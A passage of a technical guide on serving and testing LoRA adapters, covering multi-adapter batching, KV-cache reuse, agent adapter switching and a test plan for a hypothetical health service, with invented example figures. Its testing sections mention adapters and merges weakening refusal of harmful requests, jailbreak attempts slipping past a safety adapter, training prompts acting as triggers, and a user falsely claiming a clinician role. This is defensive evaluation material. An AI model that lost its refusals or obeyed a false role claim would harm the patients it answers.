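Because the health service keeps its adapters separate, one server may have to answer a parent, a pharmacist and a records clerk at once, each with a different adapter. This takes little extra memory but slows the server, and how much depends on the software. Changing adapters during a conversation takes more work, because the model usually has to process the whole conversation again.

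### Different adapters in one batch

A model handles a request in two stages. During prefill it reads the whole prompt at once, which keeps the processor's arithmetic units busy. During decoding it writes one token at a time, and most of the time goes to fetching weights from memory. Servers therefore decode many requests together in a batch, so that one fetch of the weights serves all of them. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) reports that on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, going from 1 request to 32 raised the time per step only from 11 to 13 milliseconds for short texts, and from 17 to 34 milliseconds for longer ones.

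The serving systems of the time could batch requests only if they all used exactly the same weights. Punica removed this restriction by separating the shared part of each calculation from the adapters' part:

1. The server arranges the batch so that requests with the same adapter sit next to each other.
2. It multiplies every request's vectors by the frozen matrix W in one operation.
3. A specialised routine fetches the A and B matrices for each group of requests and calculates all the side branches in parallel.
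4. The server adds each side branch's output to the result for the matching request.

On Llama 2 7B, Punica generated about 1,044 tokens per second, whether the requests shared one adapter or each had its own, while the server program vLLM generated 1,140 with no adapters. Punica's claim of 12 times the throughput of earlier systems compares it with software that could not batch different adapters together.

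*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) deals with adapter libraries too large for the graphics processor's memory. It keeps every adapter in the computer's main memory and copies to the graphics processor only those that the current batch needs. While one batch runs, it uses the waiting queue to predict which adapters the next batch will need and fetches them early. Adapters and key-value caches share one pool of memory divided into equal pages, so adapters of different ranks can be loaded and removed without leaving unusable gaps.

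The table shows how many requests per second one A100 completed with Llama 7B. The last column is for vLLM running a separate copy of the model for each adapter, with the adapter added to the weights:

| Adapters | S-LoRA, rank 8 | S-LoRA, ranks 8 to 64 | Separate copies, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.05 | 7.48 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 7.99 | 7.29 | Out of memory |
| 1,000 | 7.64 | 6.69 | Out of memory |
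| 2,000 | 7.61 | 6.71 | Out of memory |

Increasing the number of adapters from 5 to 2,000 reduced throughput by 5% at rank 8 and by 10% with mixed ranks. The loss levels off because a batch holds a limited number of requests, however many adapters there are. Sheng and colleagues also tried adding one adapter at a time to the weights and swapping it for the next. This was faster with a single adapter but slower with more than two, because the processor was partly idle during each swap.

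The vLLM server now manages adapter memory as S-LoRA does and uses routines based on Punica's, according to *PreFT* (Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues, 2026). Another server, LoRAX, loads adapters from storage when a request needs them, without delaying other requests. *LoRA Land* (2024) describes a public website that used LoRAX to serve 25 versions of Mistral-7B to thousands of users from one A100.

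Lanpouthakoun and colleagues recently measured a much larger slowdown than the 2023 papers reported. They ran vLLM on a newer H100 processor, where Llama-3.1-8B generated 3,606 tokens per second without adapters. With up to 32 adapters in use, one of their own methods stayed close to that speed and was 1.93 times as fast as ordinary LoRA. Ordinary LoRA therefore ran at roughly half the base model's speed, even at rank 1. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but a faster processor reduces the time spent on the base model, which can make the adapters' overhead a larger share of the total time. The health service should time its own server with and without adapters before it decides how many processors to rent.

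### How much memory the adapters need

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with seven weight matrices that can carry an adapter. An adapter has r(d_in + d_out) weights per matrix, and the sum of d_in + d_out over the seven matrices is 81,920. A rank-16 adapter on all of them therefore has

16 × 81,920 × 32 ≈ 42 million weights

At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per weight, this comes to 84 megabytes:

| | One | One hundred |
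|---|---|---|
| Rank-16 adapter | 84 megabytes | 8.4 gigabytes |
| Full copy of the model | 16 gigabytes | 1.6 terabytes |

The base model and 100 adapters together take up 24.4 gigabytes, which fits on one 80-gigabyte processor. A hundred full copies of the model would fill 20 of these processors and leave no memory for conversations.

The conversations often need more memory than the adapters. For every token, the key-value cache stores two vectors in each layer, and in this model each vector has 1,024 numbers:

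32 layers × 2 vectors × 1,024 numbers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes per token

A 20,000-token conversation takes up 2.6 gigabytes of memory, as much as 31 adapters. The health service has only three adapters, so the number and length of its conversations will determine how much hardware it needs.

### Why a switch means reading the text again

The two vectors in the cache are a key and a value. When the model writes a token, attention compares that token's query with the key of every earlier token and uses the results to weight the earlier tokens' values. Later text does not affect the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the model can calculate them once and store them.

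They do depend on the adapter. In a given layer, the base model's key for a token and the adapted model's key are

k = W_K x and k′ = (W_K + ΔW_K) x′

The adapter changes the key matrix W_K by ΔW_K. It also changes the layer's input vector x, because x is the output of earlier adapted layers. Even an adapter that does not change the attention matrices therefore alters the keys and values in later layers. vLLM includes the adapter's identity in the label of each stored cache block, so a request with one adapter never reuses keys and values computed with another.

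Suppose a conversation has 20,000 tokens and the system switches five times, each time to an adapter that has not read it. The model then reads

5 × 20,000 = 100,000 tokens

again. Reading takes about two operations per weight for each token, or 1.6 quadrillion operations for an 8-billion-weight model. At an assumed 400 trillion useful operations per second, the five switches add four seconds of waiting, not counting the work of attention. If the switches come at equal intervals while the conversation grows to 20,000 tokens, the total is 60,000 tokens. Returning to an earlier adapter is cheaper if the server has kept that adapter's cache, but each extra cache of the full conversation occupies another 2.6 gigabytes.

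A developer could ignore the mismatch and let an ordinary adapter use the base model's cache. Rajput (2026) tried this in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, using Qwen3-1.7B and two rank-16 adapters, one for answering questions about supplied texts and one for school mathematics. The base model read the prompt, and the adapter processed only the last prompt token and the answer. With 8,000-token prompts, the wait for the first token fell from 486 to 30 milliseconds, not counting the 417 milliseconds the base model took to read the text.

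The loss of quality was modest but inconsistent. Mathematics accuracy fell from 54.4% to 49.8% with one trained adapter, but by only 0.8 points with a second, trained from a different random start. The question-answering score was unchanged with 700 tokens of text, but fell by 6.6 points with 2,000 and by 4.5 with 8,000. The mathematics answers also grew longer, so they took more time to complete despite the faster start. Rajput tested only one small model and did not measure the effect on a behaviour such as caution.

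### Activated LoRA

Researchers at IBM designed an adapter that can use the base model's cache without any mismatch. Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, leave the weights unchanged for all the text before a chosen point and adapt them only from there on. A short invocation sequence, often three or four tokens long, marks the point. For the token at position i, the key is

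k_i = W_K x_i before the invocation, and k_i = (W_K + ΔW_K) x_i from the invocation onwards

The same rule applies to queries and values. Up to the invocation, every internal vector is identical to the base model's, so the adapter can reuse the base model's stored keys and values without error. Likewise, if an Activated LoRA adapter checks a question first, the base model can answer it without processing the question again. Several adapters can also share one copy of the text.

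However, the text an adapter writes cannot be shared this way, because its keys and values come from the adapted weights. In the earlier example, each of the five switches might go to an Activated LoRA adapter with a 4-token invocation and a 200-token answer that later steps need. The model would then have to process about 5 × 204 = 1,020 tokens that are not in the shared cache, compared with 100,000 for ordinary adapters.

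Greenewald and colleagues timed seven models with up to 14 billion weights. The base model answered a prompt in 256 tokens, and an adapter then judged the answer in 16. With activated LoRA, the judging step was 2 to 7 times as fast as with ordinary LoRA for prompts of 250 tokens, and more than 20 times as fast for most models on the longest prompts. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (Li, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version for vLLM and reports a speed-up of up to 58 times for the adapter's whole step. These figures are for very short outputs. The relative gain shrinks for longer ones, because writing them takes about the same time with either kind of adapter.

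Greenewald and colleagues also compared accuracy on seven tasks with four models each, and found no consistent difference. The median gap was zero, and the mean was 0.6 points in favour of ordinary LoRA, but the results differed by type of task. Activated LoRA was ahead by 3.1 points on the four multiple-choice tasks. In the published scores, ordinary LoRA was ahead by an average of 5.4 points on the three tasks that required written text. Most of that lead comes from one task, rewriting Hindi sentences, where Activated LoRA scored 35% on Llama 3.1 8B and ordinary LoRA 86%. Li and colleagues likewise mention a slight loss on complex tasks with longer outputs.

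On tasks close to its intended use, Activated LoRA did nearly as well as existing adapters for the same model, IBM's Granite 3.2 8B. On one test, it was better at recognising questions that the supplied documents could not answer (82.2 against 77.4), and on another it was equal. It missed 13.7% of attempts to trick the model into unsafe answers, while ordinary LoRA missed 10.2%. For a safety check, that difference could outweigh the time saved.

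The design also gives up some capacity. An Activated LoRA adapter has to work with the base model's representation of the earlier text, whereas an ordinary adapter can change that representation so that the information it needs is easy to find. An Activated LoRA adapter sometimes needs a higher rank to compensate. Developers also have to train it in this form from the start.

### Using the adapter only to read the prompt

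PreFT (prefill-only fine-tuning) does the opposite. The adapter is active while the model reads the prompt, and the base model then writes the answer alone. The adapter can still affect the answer because the keys and values it produced remain in the cache. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues developed the method to avoid the slowest part of serving many adapters, which is fetching different adapter weights for each request at every decoding step.

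| | Ordinary LoRA | Activated LoRA | PreFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights used to read earlier text | Adapted | Base | Adapted |
| Weights used to write the answer | Adapted | Adapted | Base |
| Different adapters can share a cache | No | Yes, up to the invocation | No |
| Main benefit | Full control of reading and writing | Fast switches in long conversations | More tokens per second with many adapters |

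A server with 512 adapters generated 1.83 times as many tokens per second with prefill-only LoRA as with ordinary LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B, and 1.87 times as many on the 70B version. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues also tried the prefill-only approach with ReFT, a method that edits the model's internal vectors instead of its weights, and gained slightly more speed.

Prefill-only adapters lose some quality. After supervised fine-tuning on general instructions, their test scores did not differ significantly from those of ordinary adapters over all the comparisons combined, but on Llama-3.1-8B the prefill-only LoRA adapters scored 0.1 to 3.1 points lower at all four ranks. After reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, the prefill-only versions of both methods scored a statistically significant 2.0 points lower on average.

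To test whether the adapter's influence fades as the answer gets longer, as they expected, the researchers asked for texts of set lengths, up to tens of thousands of tokens. Prefill-only LoRA kept to the requested length as well as ordinary LoRA did in every range. Prefill-only ReFT failed differently, by writing far more than the prompt asked for. The LoRA result is encouraging for behaviours that have to last, although keeping to a length is much easier to measure than staying cautious.

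### An agent that changes its own adapter

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a file editor or a web search. Two systems from 2026 let the chosen adapter take over the agent's work until the next switch, whereas in *Adaptive Minds* the base model stays in charge and calls adapters as tools.

*Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)* (Ge, 2026) tested this with two invented notations: Fauxjson, which is JSON with its symbols swapped, and Fauxthon, which is Python with its keywords and symbols swapped. Ge trained a rank-16 adapter for each on 20,000 examples, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In each task, the agent had to translate a data file into one format and then write a program to process it. The agent passed only if the file was correct and the program worked on all ten inputs.

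The table gives the number of tasks passed out of 50 for each combination. The fused adapter is a single adapter trained on both notations, and a subagent is a separate model that receives written instructions from the main one:

| Set-up | JSON, Python | Fauxjson, Python | JSON, Fauxthon | Fauxjson, Fauxthon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 64 |
| Fused adapter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
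| Arrow | 41 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 43 |
| Subagents | 38 | 2 | 19 | 0 | 59 |
| Adapter chosen by file type | 45 | 18 | 30 | 8 | 101 |
| Adapter chosen by the model | 45 | 37 | 30 | 4 | 116 |

The fused adapter had learned both notations better than the separate adapters. When Ge tested each skill alone, the fused adapter translated 44 of 50 files correctly, against 23 for the Fauxjson adapter, and passed 360 of 500 program tests, against 290 for the Fauxthon adapter. In Ge's analysis, it failed as an agent because it had forgotten ordinary JSON and Python. Switching adapters avoided this loss because the base model was still available for everything else.

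The model's own choices beat the file-type rule because of a single column of the results. The Fauxjson adapter could also write Python, and the model used it that way, but the rule never did. On tasks that required both notations, the model did worse than the rule. It passed 37 and 30 out of 50 tasks with one new notation at a time, which would predict about 22 passes with both if the two steps were independent, but it passed 4.

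Switching also produced less text than using subagents, especially in failed attempts, where the median was 797 output tokens with switching and 36,731 with subagents. In successful attempts, the medians were 834 and 1,071. These counts leave out the text that the model has to process again after each switch. Ge states that software for sharing the cache between adapters already exists, but the cited work covers only Activated LoRA, and the experiment used ordinary LoRA adapters. The results also come from one model, one training run and a library of two adapters.

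### Separate adapters for planning, searching and writing

In *WeAct*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) applied switching to a more realistic job, answering difficult questions by searching the web. They trained three adapters for Qwen3-32B, one to plan the work, one to search for evidence and check it, and one to write the answer. Each adapter received the earlier steps of a task as context, but learned only from the outputs of its own stage and from the command that hands control back. The agent loads and releases adapters with two tool commands, and only one adapter is active at a time.

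There are two versions. In one, the software runs the three stages in a fixed order, and in the other the model chooses which adapter to load. The table gives average accuracy over eight sets of questions:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Prompted agent without training | 33.1 |
| Best merge of the three adapters | 35.7 |
| One adapter for all stages, with as many weights as the three together | 38.7 |
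| Full fine-tuning | 42.8 |
| WeAct, model chooses | 43.2 |
| WeAct, fixed order | 45.5 |

The version with a fixed order, in which the model does not choose, therefore had the best result. Each average has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so its 2.7-point lead over full fine-tuning is suggestive, while the 0.4-point lead of the version in which the model chooses could easily be chance. The advantage over a single adapter and over merging is much clearer.

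Shi and colleagues settled on three stages after finer divisions proved unstable. They had used GPT-5.4 to label the steps in example tasks, at first with separate categories for retrieving and verifying evidence, and later with one for recapping progress. Small changes in the labelling rules moved the same kind of step from one category to another, and one change altered the labels of 36 of 78 messages. The researchers found this instability in the training labels and did not train and compare adapters for the finer stages, but an adapter cannot learn a clear role from inconsistently labelled examples.

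WeAct rebuilds the cache at every switch, but in 50 runs on web questions, loading adapters and rebuilding the cache took only 2.8% of the total time with a fixed order and 8.2% when the model chose. This is partly because the agent switches just a few times per question, and because the software replaces older search results with short placeholders, which leaves less text to read again. The server handled one task at a time, so the test does not measure how much switching would slow down a busy system.

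Separate adapters also made updates easier. Shi and colleagues retrained only the writing adapter on new examples, which raised the fixed-order version's scores on two tests of report quality by 2.4 and 1.2 points. Adding a fourth adapter for calculations in code raised scores on three science and programming tests by 0.5 to 2.5 points.

When a doctor asks the health service's assistant to summarise a record and then check the doses, the order of the two stages is known in advance. The software can therefore run the records adapter first and the clinicians' adapter second, as in the fixed-order version of WeAct, rather than let the model choose. For a 20,000-token record, the one switch takes about a second at the processing speed assumed earlier, so ordinary adapters are good enough. Activated LoRA would be worth its extra training if the service wanted to run several short checks after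 every answer, such as whether each dose appears in the reference text.

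## Testing the adapters and the router together

When a finished system gives a bad answer, the fault may be in the adapter, the router or how the two work together. The health service can narrow down the cause by testing the adapters first, then the router on its own, then the whole system. The service's figures in this section are invented.

### The test grid

The service runs every adapter on every task, including the tasks meant for the others. It also runs the base model with the best prompt that staff can write for each task, because an adapter has to beat that prompt to be worth keeping. The single adapter trained on all three sets of examples belongs in the grid for the same reason. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that pass:

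| | Public questions | Clinical questions | Record summaries | Harmful requests refused | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with prompt | 84 | 78 | 71 | 96 | 80 |
| Single adapter for all three | 86 | 83 | 93 | 94 | 78 |
| Public adapter | 91 | 52 | 30 | 97 | 79 |
| Clinicians' adapter | 46 | 88 | 35 | 88 | 78 |
| Records adapter | 40 | 41 | 95 | 90 | 61 |

Each adapter beats the prompt on its own task, by 7, 10 and 24 points, but beats the single adapter by only 5, 5 and 2. The service's operators have to decide whether that smaller lead justifies running a router.

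Low scores on another adapter's task are expected, since the clinicians' adapter is meant to write answers that fail the public test. They also show that routing a public question to the clinicians' adapter by mistake lowers the chance of a suitable answer from 91% to 46%.

No adapter should lower the scores in the last two columns. The records adapter's 19-point loss on general questions matters little if that adapter only writes summaries. The clinicians' adapter has a refusal rate for harmful requests 8 points lower than the prompted model's, which is more serious because clinicians can type anything.

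The service should keep this test fixed so that it can be repeated. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, a guide for developers adding adapters to Apple's on-device model, recommends one standard evaluation for every adapter and every version of the base model, plus a safety test.

### The router on its own

To test the router, staff label a set of requests with the adapter each one should go to, then compare the labels with the router's choices. The model doesn't need to write any answers.

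Suppose the service ignored the login and chose adapters from the text alone. If 80% of requests come from the public and the router sends 2% of those to the clinicians' adapter, the share of all requests that get the wrong degree of caution is

0.80 × 0.02 = 0.016

That is 1.6%, or 16,000 in a million. The full table for a million requests might look like this:

| Intended adapter | Sent to public | Sent to clinicians | Sent to records | No adapter |
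|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public (800,000) | 780,000 | 16,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Clinicians (150,000) | 9,000 | 138,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Records (50,000) | 0 | 2,000 | 48,000 | 0 |

The router sends 96.6% of requests to the right adapter, but more than one in ten of the 156,000 requests that reach the clinicians' adapter come from the public.

Average answer quality hides the problem even better. If the base model with its prompt handles the requests that get no adapter, the grid predicts a pass rate on public questions of

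0.975 × 91 + 0.02 × 46 + 0.005 × 84 ≈ 90.1%

The overall score would be 91% with perfect routing, and the 0.9-point drop caused by routing errors is easy to mistake for noise. A test that checked only medical facts might show no drop at all, because misrouted answers can still be factually correct.

The service can weight each kind of error by the harm it does:

H = Σ n_ij c_ij / N

Here n_ij is the number of requests meant for adapter i that went to j, c_ij is the harm of that error and N is the total number of requests. If staff set c_ij to 100 for a public question that reaches the clinicians' adapter, 20 for one that gets no adapter, and 1 for every other error, H is 1.69.

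A more cautious router might send only 1,600 public questions to the clinicians' adapter, but 45,000 clinical questions to the public one. Its accuracy is lower, at 94.4%, yet H falls to 0.29. It makes 14,400 fewer errors of the first kind and 36,000 more of the second, so it is better whenever the first kind is more than 2.5 times as harmful as the second. The exact weights therefore hardly matter here, but staff should still agree on them before they see the results.

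Rare errors take many test requests to measure. Ten errors in 500 public requests is a rate of 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1.1% to 3.6%, or 9,000 to 29,000 requests in a million. Even if a test of 500 found no errors, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%. A login check is safer than any of these routers, but the service should still run the same test on it to catch programming mistakes.

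The columns of the table can also show whether the router is using only a few of the adapters. *ReMix* (2026) describes trained routers that put nearly all their weight on a few adapters, a problem that grew worse during training. An adapter that almost never receives a request may be unnecessary, or the router may have failed to learn when to use it.

### The whole system

The grid and the routing table together predict how the system should score. If it does clearly worse, the misrouted requests may be harder than average, or the software may be pairing an adapter with the wrong prompt. This test also needs requests that the earlier ones leave out:

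| Type of request | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Fits no adapter, public | A poem about the sea | The public adapter stays on and adds no medical warning |
| Fits no adapter, clinician | Turning a staff rota into a table | The base model answers with the clinical prompt |
| Mixed | "Summarise this record and check the doses" | The records adapter writes the summary, then the clinicians' adapter checks it |
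| Claimed role | A member of the public writes "I am a ward pharmacist" | The public adapter stays on |
| Long conversation | Thirty questions about paracetamol, then a request for a personal dose | The assistant is as cautious as it would have been at the start |

For long conversations, staff can ask the same test question at the first, tenth and thirtieth turns and compare the answers. They should also ask it just after the router switches adapters, because the conversation will contain text generated with the previous adapter, and the new one may continue in the same style.

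Ding reported in March 2026 that adapters which are harmless alone can weaken refusal when combined. The service therefore has to test the combinations it will use, because testing each adapter separately can't show that a combination is safe. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) similarly warns that a model may lose its resistance to attacks when merged, and that the loss may depend on the merging method. Tang and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result across tasks as well as the average, because merging a safety adapter with others can dilute its effect.

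The number of combinations grows quickly. Three adapters can form 7 sets of one or more, and ten can form 1,023, without counting variations in adapter strength. Limiting what the router can combine makes testing manageable. The health service activates one adapter at a time, so it mainly has to test the different orders in which adapters can follow one another in a conversation.

### Off-target effects

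An adapter can do well on requests like its training examples and badly on others, as the prompt-safety classifiers described earlier did. The tests for refusal, accuracy and tone should therefore include subjects not covered in training, careless spelling and any other languages patients use.

**Refusal.** In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues trained adapters for four models on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 harmful requests. Models trained on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions often replied with a single letter or word. The safety classifier Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. The adapters had damaged the models' ability to hold a conversation, and these labels made that damage look like a loss of safety.

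The records adapter could fail in the same way by answering a harmful request with empty headings. Staff should count such replies separately from refusals and harmful answers, and read a sample themselves.

The choice of judge and harmful requests can also affect the result. For adapters trained on general instructions, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Llama Guard's scores did not match those of a second judge, which checked only whether the model had complied. One reason for such disagreement is that a model can comply without doing much harm. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model went along with a request for hate speech but wrote something essentially harmless. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' conclusions also changed with the collection of harmful requests. Using two judges and several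 collections makes the result less likely to depend on any one of them. The test set also needs harmless requests that look dangerous, to catch an adapter that refuses too much.

If refusals have fallen, the service can retrain with safety examples or try one of the repairs described earlier, then run every test again. If it used inoculation during training, it should also test with prompts that resemble the training prompt, in case they act as triggers.

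The questions that test accuracy should cover arithmetic, general knowledge and medical topics missing from the training data. Staff should compare the adapter with the base model question by question, because gains in one subject can hide losses in another.

To test tone, graders can read unlabelled answers from all the adapters in random order and decide which audience each answer suits. A program can measure simpler signs of tone, such as the share of answers about opening hours that contain a medical warning.

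### Telling a gain from noise

The starting values of A and the order of the training examples are random. A number called the seed determines both, so a different seed gives a different adapter. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model with five seeds on identical data and settings. In the most extreme case, the model complied with 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. Results also varied when they tested one model repeatedly, because its output was partly random.

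The service should therefore train each adapter with several seeds before it compares methods. For two methods with n runs each, the uncertainty of the difference between their averages is roughly

√(s₁²/n + s₂²/n)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations between runs. With five runs each and standard deviations of 2 points, this comes to 1.3 points, so a lead of 2 points could easily be luck. Several seeds show whether a training recipe is reliable, but patients will get answers from one particular file, and that file needs its own safety test.

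The questions used to choose settings must also be separate from those used to report results. If staff try ten settings and report the best score on the same questions, part of that score is luck. Alderete and colleagues estimated that choosing the learning rate on their test questions could by itself have produced an apparent gain of 1.03 points. Staff should use one set of questions to choose the learning rate, the rank and the router's threshold, and leave another set untouched until the final evaluation.

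The method that an adapter is compared with deserves as much tuning as the adapter. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) examined 64 papers on improved versions of LoRA. The researchers had used a fixed learning rate in 46 of them and had tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together in only one. When Lee and colleagues tuned plain LoRA and nine variants themselves, all ten reached peak performance within 1% to 2% of each other.

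Their results for PiSSA, a variant that starts A and B from the strongest pieces of the original weight matrix, show how a gain can appear. These are percentages of mathematics problems that Gemma-3-1B solved, averaged over three runs:

| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5 | 20.7 |
| 0.00063 | 20.5 | 19.1 |
| 0.0011 | 19.8 | 15.5 |

Testing only at the lowest rate would put PiSSA ahead by 4.6 points, while testing only at the highest would put it behind by 4.3. With each method at its best rate, PiSSA leads by 0.2 points, well within the variation between runs.

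He and colleagues saw the same pattern on a larger model. At a very low learning rate, one variant beat plain LoRA by 11 points on school mathematics. After tuning, the best variant led by 0.08 points, which is too small to be meaningful with only one seed per run. These studies don't rule out every published gain. Lee and colleagues retested nine variants on models of up to 13 billion weights. They mention but did not test LoRA-One, whose developers reported a gain of about 2% after a thorough search.

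There is less evidence about routers. In *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, Li (2025) found that a well-tuned nearest-neighbour router, which looks up similar past requests and picks the model that worked for them, matched and often beat more complex trained routers. Li tested routing between whole models, so the result may not apply to adapters. For adapters, *Learning to Select, Not Relearn* (2026) reports that picking one at full strength worked as well as or better than blending several.

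A test plan in *Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) is a good model for comparing routers. Every router uses the same trained adapters and gets the same number of tuning trials. The plan includes a router that picks adapters at random and one that uses the correct answers, which is clearly labelled as impossible to deploy. The JevSoup results showed why the random router is worth including. The health service should also test its prompts on the same questions as the adapters, with the same number of attempts.

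### When the base model changes

An adapter is trained for one version of its base model, and upgrading the model can break it. If the new model has a different structure, the old adapter file won't load. For example, Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers and its successor, Qwen3.5-2B, has 24. If the structure stays the same, the file still loads, so the damage is harder to notice.

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured such a case in *Heirloom*, using adapters that had learned how 19 people tag films. They copied the adapters to an updated version of the same 4-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell for 18 of the 19 people, and by 7.2 points on average. The updated model also changed 23% of the answers that the old one had got right.

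Chen and colleagues define the negative flip rate as the share of previously correct answers that become wrong. Suppose the clinicians' adapter answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly before an upgrade. If the upgrade makes 100 of those answers wrong and corrects 100 others, accuracy stays at 80%, but the negative flip rate is 12.5%. Clinicians who relied on the answers that are now wrong would notice the change. The service should store the old system's answers to its test questions so that it can calculate this rate.

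An old adapter can still be better than none after the base model is updated. In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B further on four kinds of text in turn and attached an old adapter after each stage. The adapter always performed worse than it had on the original model, but the updated model performed better with it than without it. Performance dropped least after the last stage, when the model had been trained the most, so the amount of further training is a poor guide to how much worse an old adapter will perform.

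Retraining the adapters is the reliable option. Xu and colleagues assume this takes about 4 hours on one graphics processor per adapter, or 8,000 hours for a provider with 2,000 adapters. For the health service's three adapters with five seeds each, it would take 60 hours and cost $120 at the price assumed earlier, far less than the staff time for testing.

Retraining also requires the training data, which is a problem if the service has deleted it for privacy. Chen and colleagues got around this by having the old adapted model label stored inputs and training the new adapter to match its predictions. This came within 1.7 points of retraining with the original labels on film tagging, but retraining with those labels did better on headline writing. The health service can avoid the problem by keeping its invented patient records.

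A provider can also stop supporting adapters. Apple required developers to train a separate adapter for each version of its on-device model. Support will end with version 27 of its operating systems, according to a June 2026 reply in its developer forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. Existing customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, and their fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the base model, according to a company email quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. A service that holds the weights of an open model can stay on the old version until the new adapters pass their tests. OpenAI advises running representative requests on both models before any switch and comparing the outputs, speed and cost.

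### Versions, logs and withdrawal

For each adapter, the service should record:

- the exact version of the base model
- the training data, settings and seed
- the system prompt that goes with it
- the test results and who approved them

The router, its threshold and its adapter descriptions need version numbers too. Adding a fourth adapter can draw requests away from the other three, so staff should repeat the routing test whenever the library changes.

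Serving software keeps some of these records. For example, vLLM can list each loaded adapter with its base model and file location. The log for each answer should also contain the time, the adapter and its version, and the reason for the choice, such as "login" or a similarity score. The log can omit the request text to limit the harm from a leak.

An adapter's name may not identify its version. In an example from NVIDIA's documentation for its Dynamo serving software, the adapter is called "customer-support-lora" in requests, but its file is called "customer-support-v1". If a developer later loads a second version under the same name, nobody can tell from a log of requests which version was used. Putting the version in the adapter's name, as in "clinician-v4", avoids this.

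Suppose staff discover that clinician-v4 sometimes leaves a contraindication out of its dose tables. They can withdraw it in this order:

1. Point the router to the previous version, if it passed the same tests, or to the base model with the clinical prompt.
2. Unload the faulty adapter. vLLM accepts a command for this while the server is running.
3. Remove the file from the folder that the server loads adapters from. With one of vLLM's plug-ins, a request that names a missing adapter makes the server look for it and load it again.
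4. Use the log to find every answer that clinician-v4 wrote, and warn the clinicians who received them.
5. Add the failed questions to the permanent test set before training a replacement.

Unloading the public adapter without a fallback would leave the public with the bare base model, so the service should keep in reserve a cautious system prompt that has passed the same tests.
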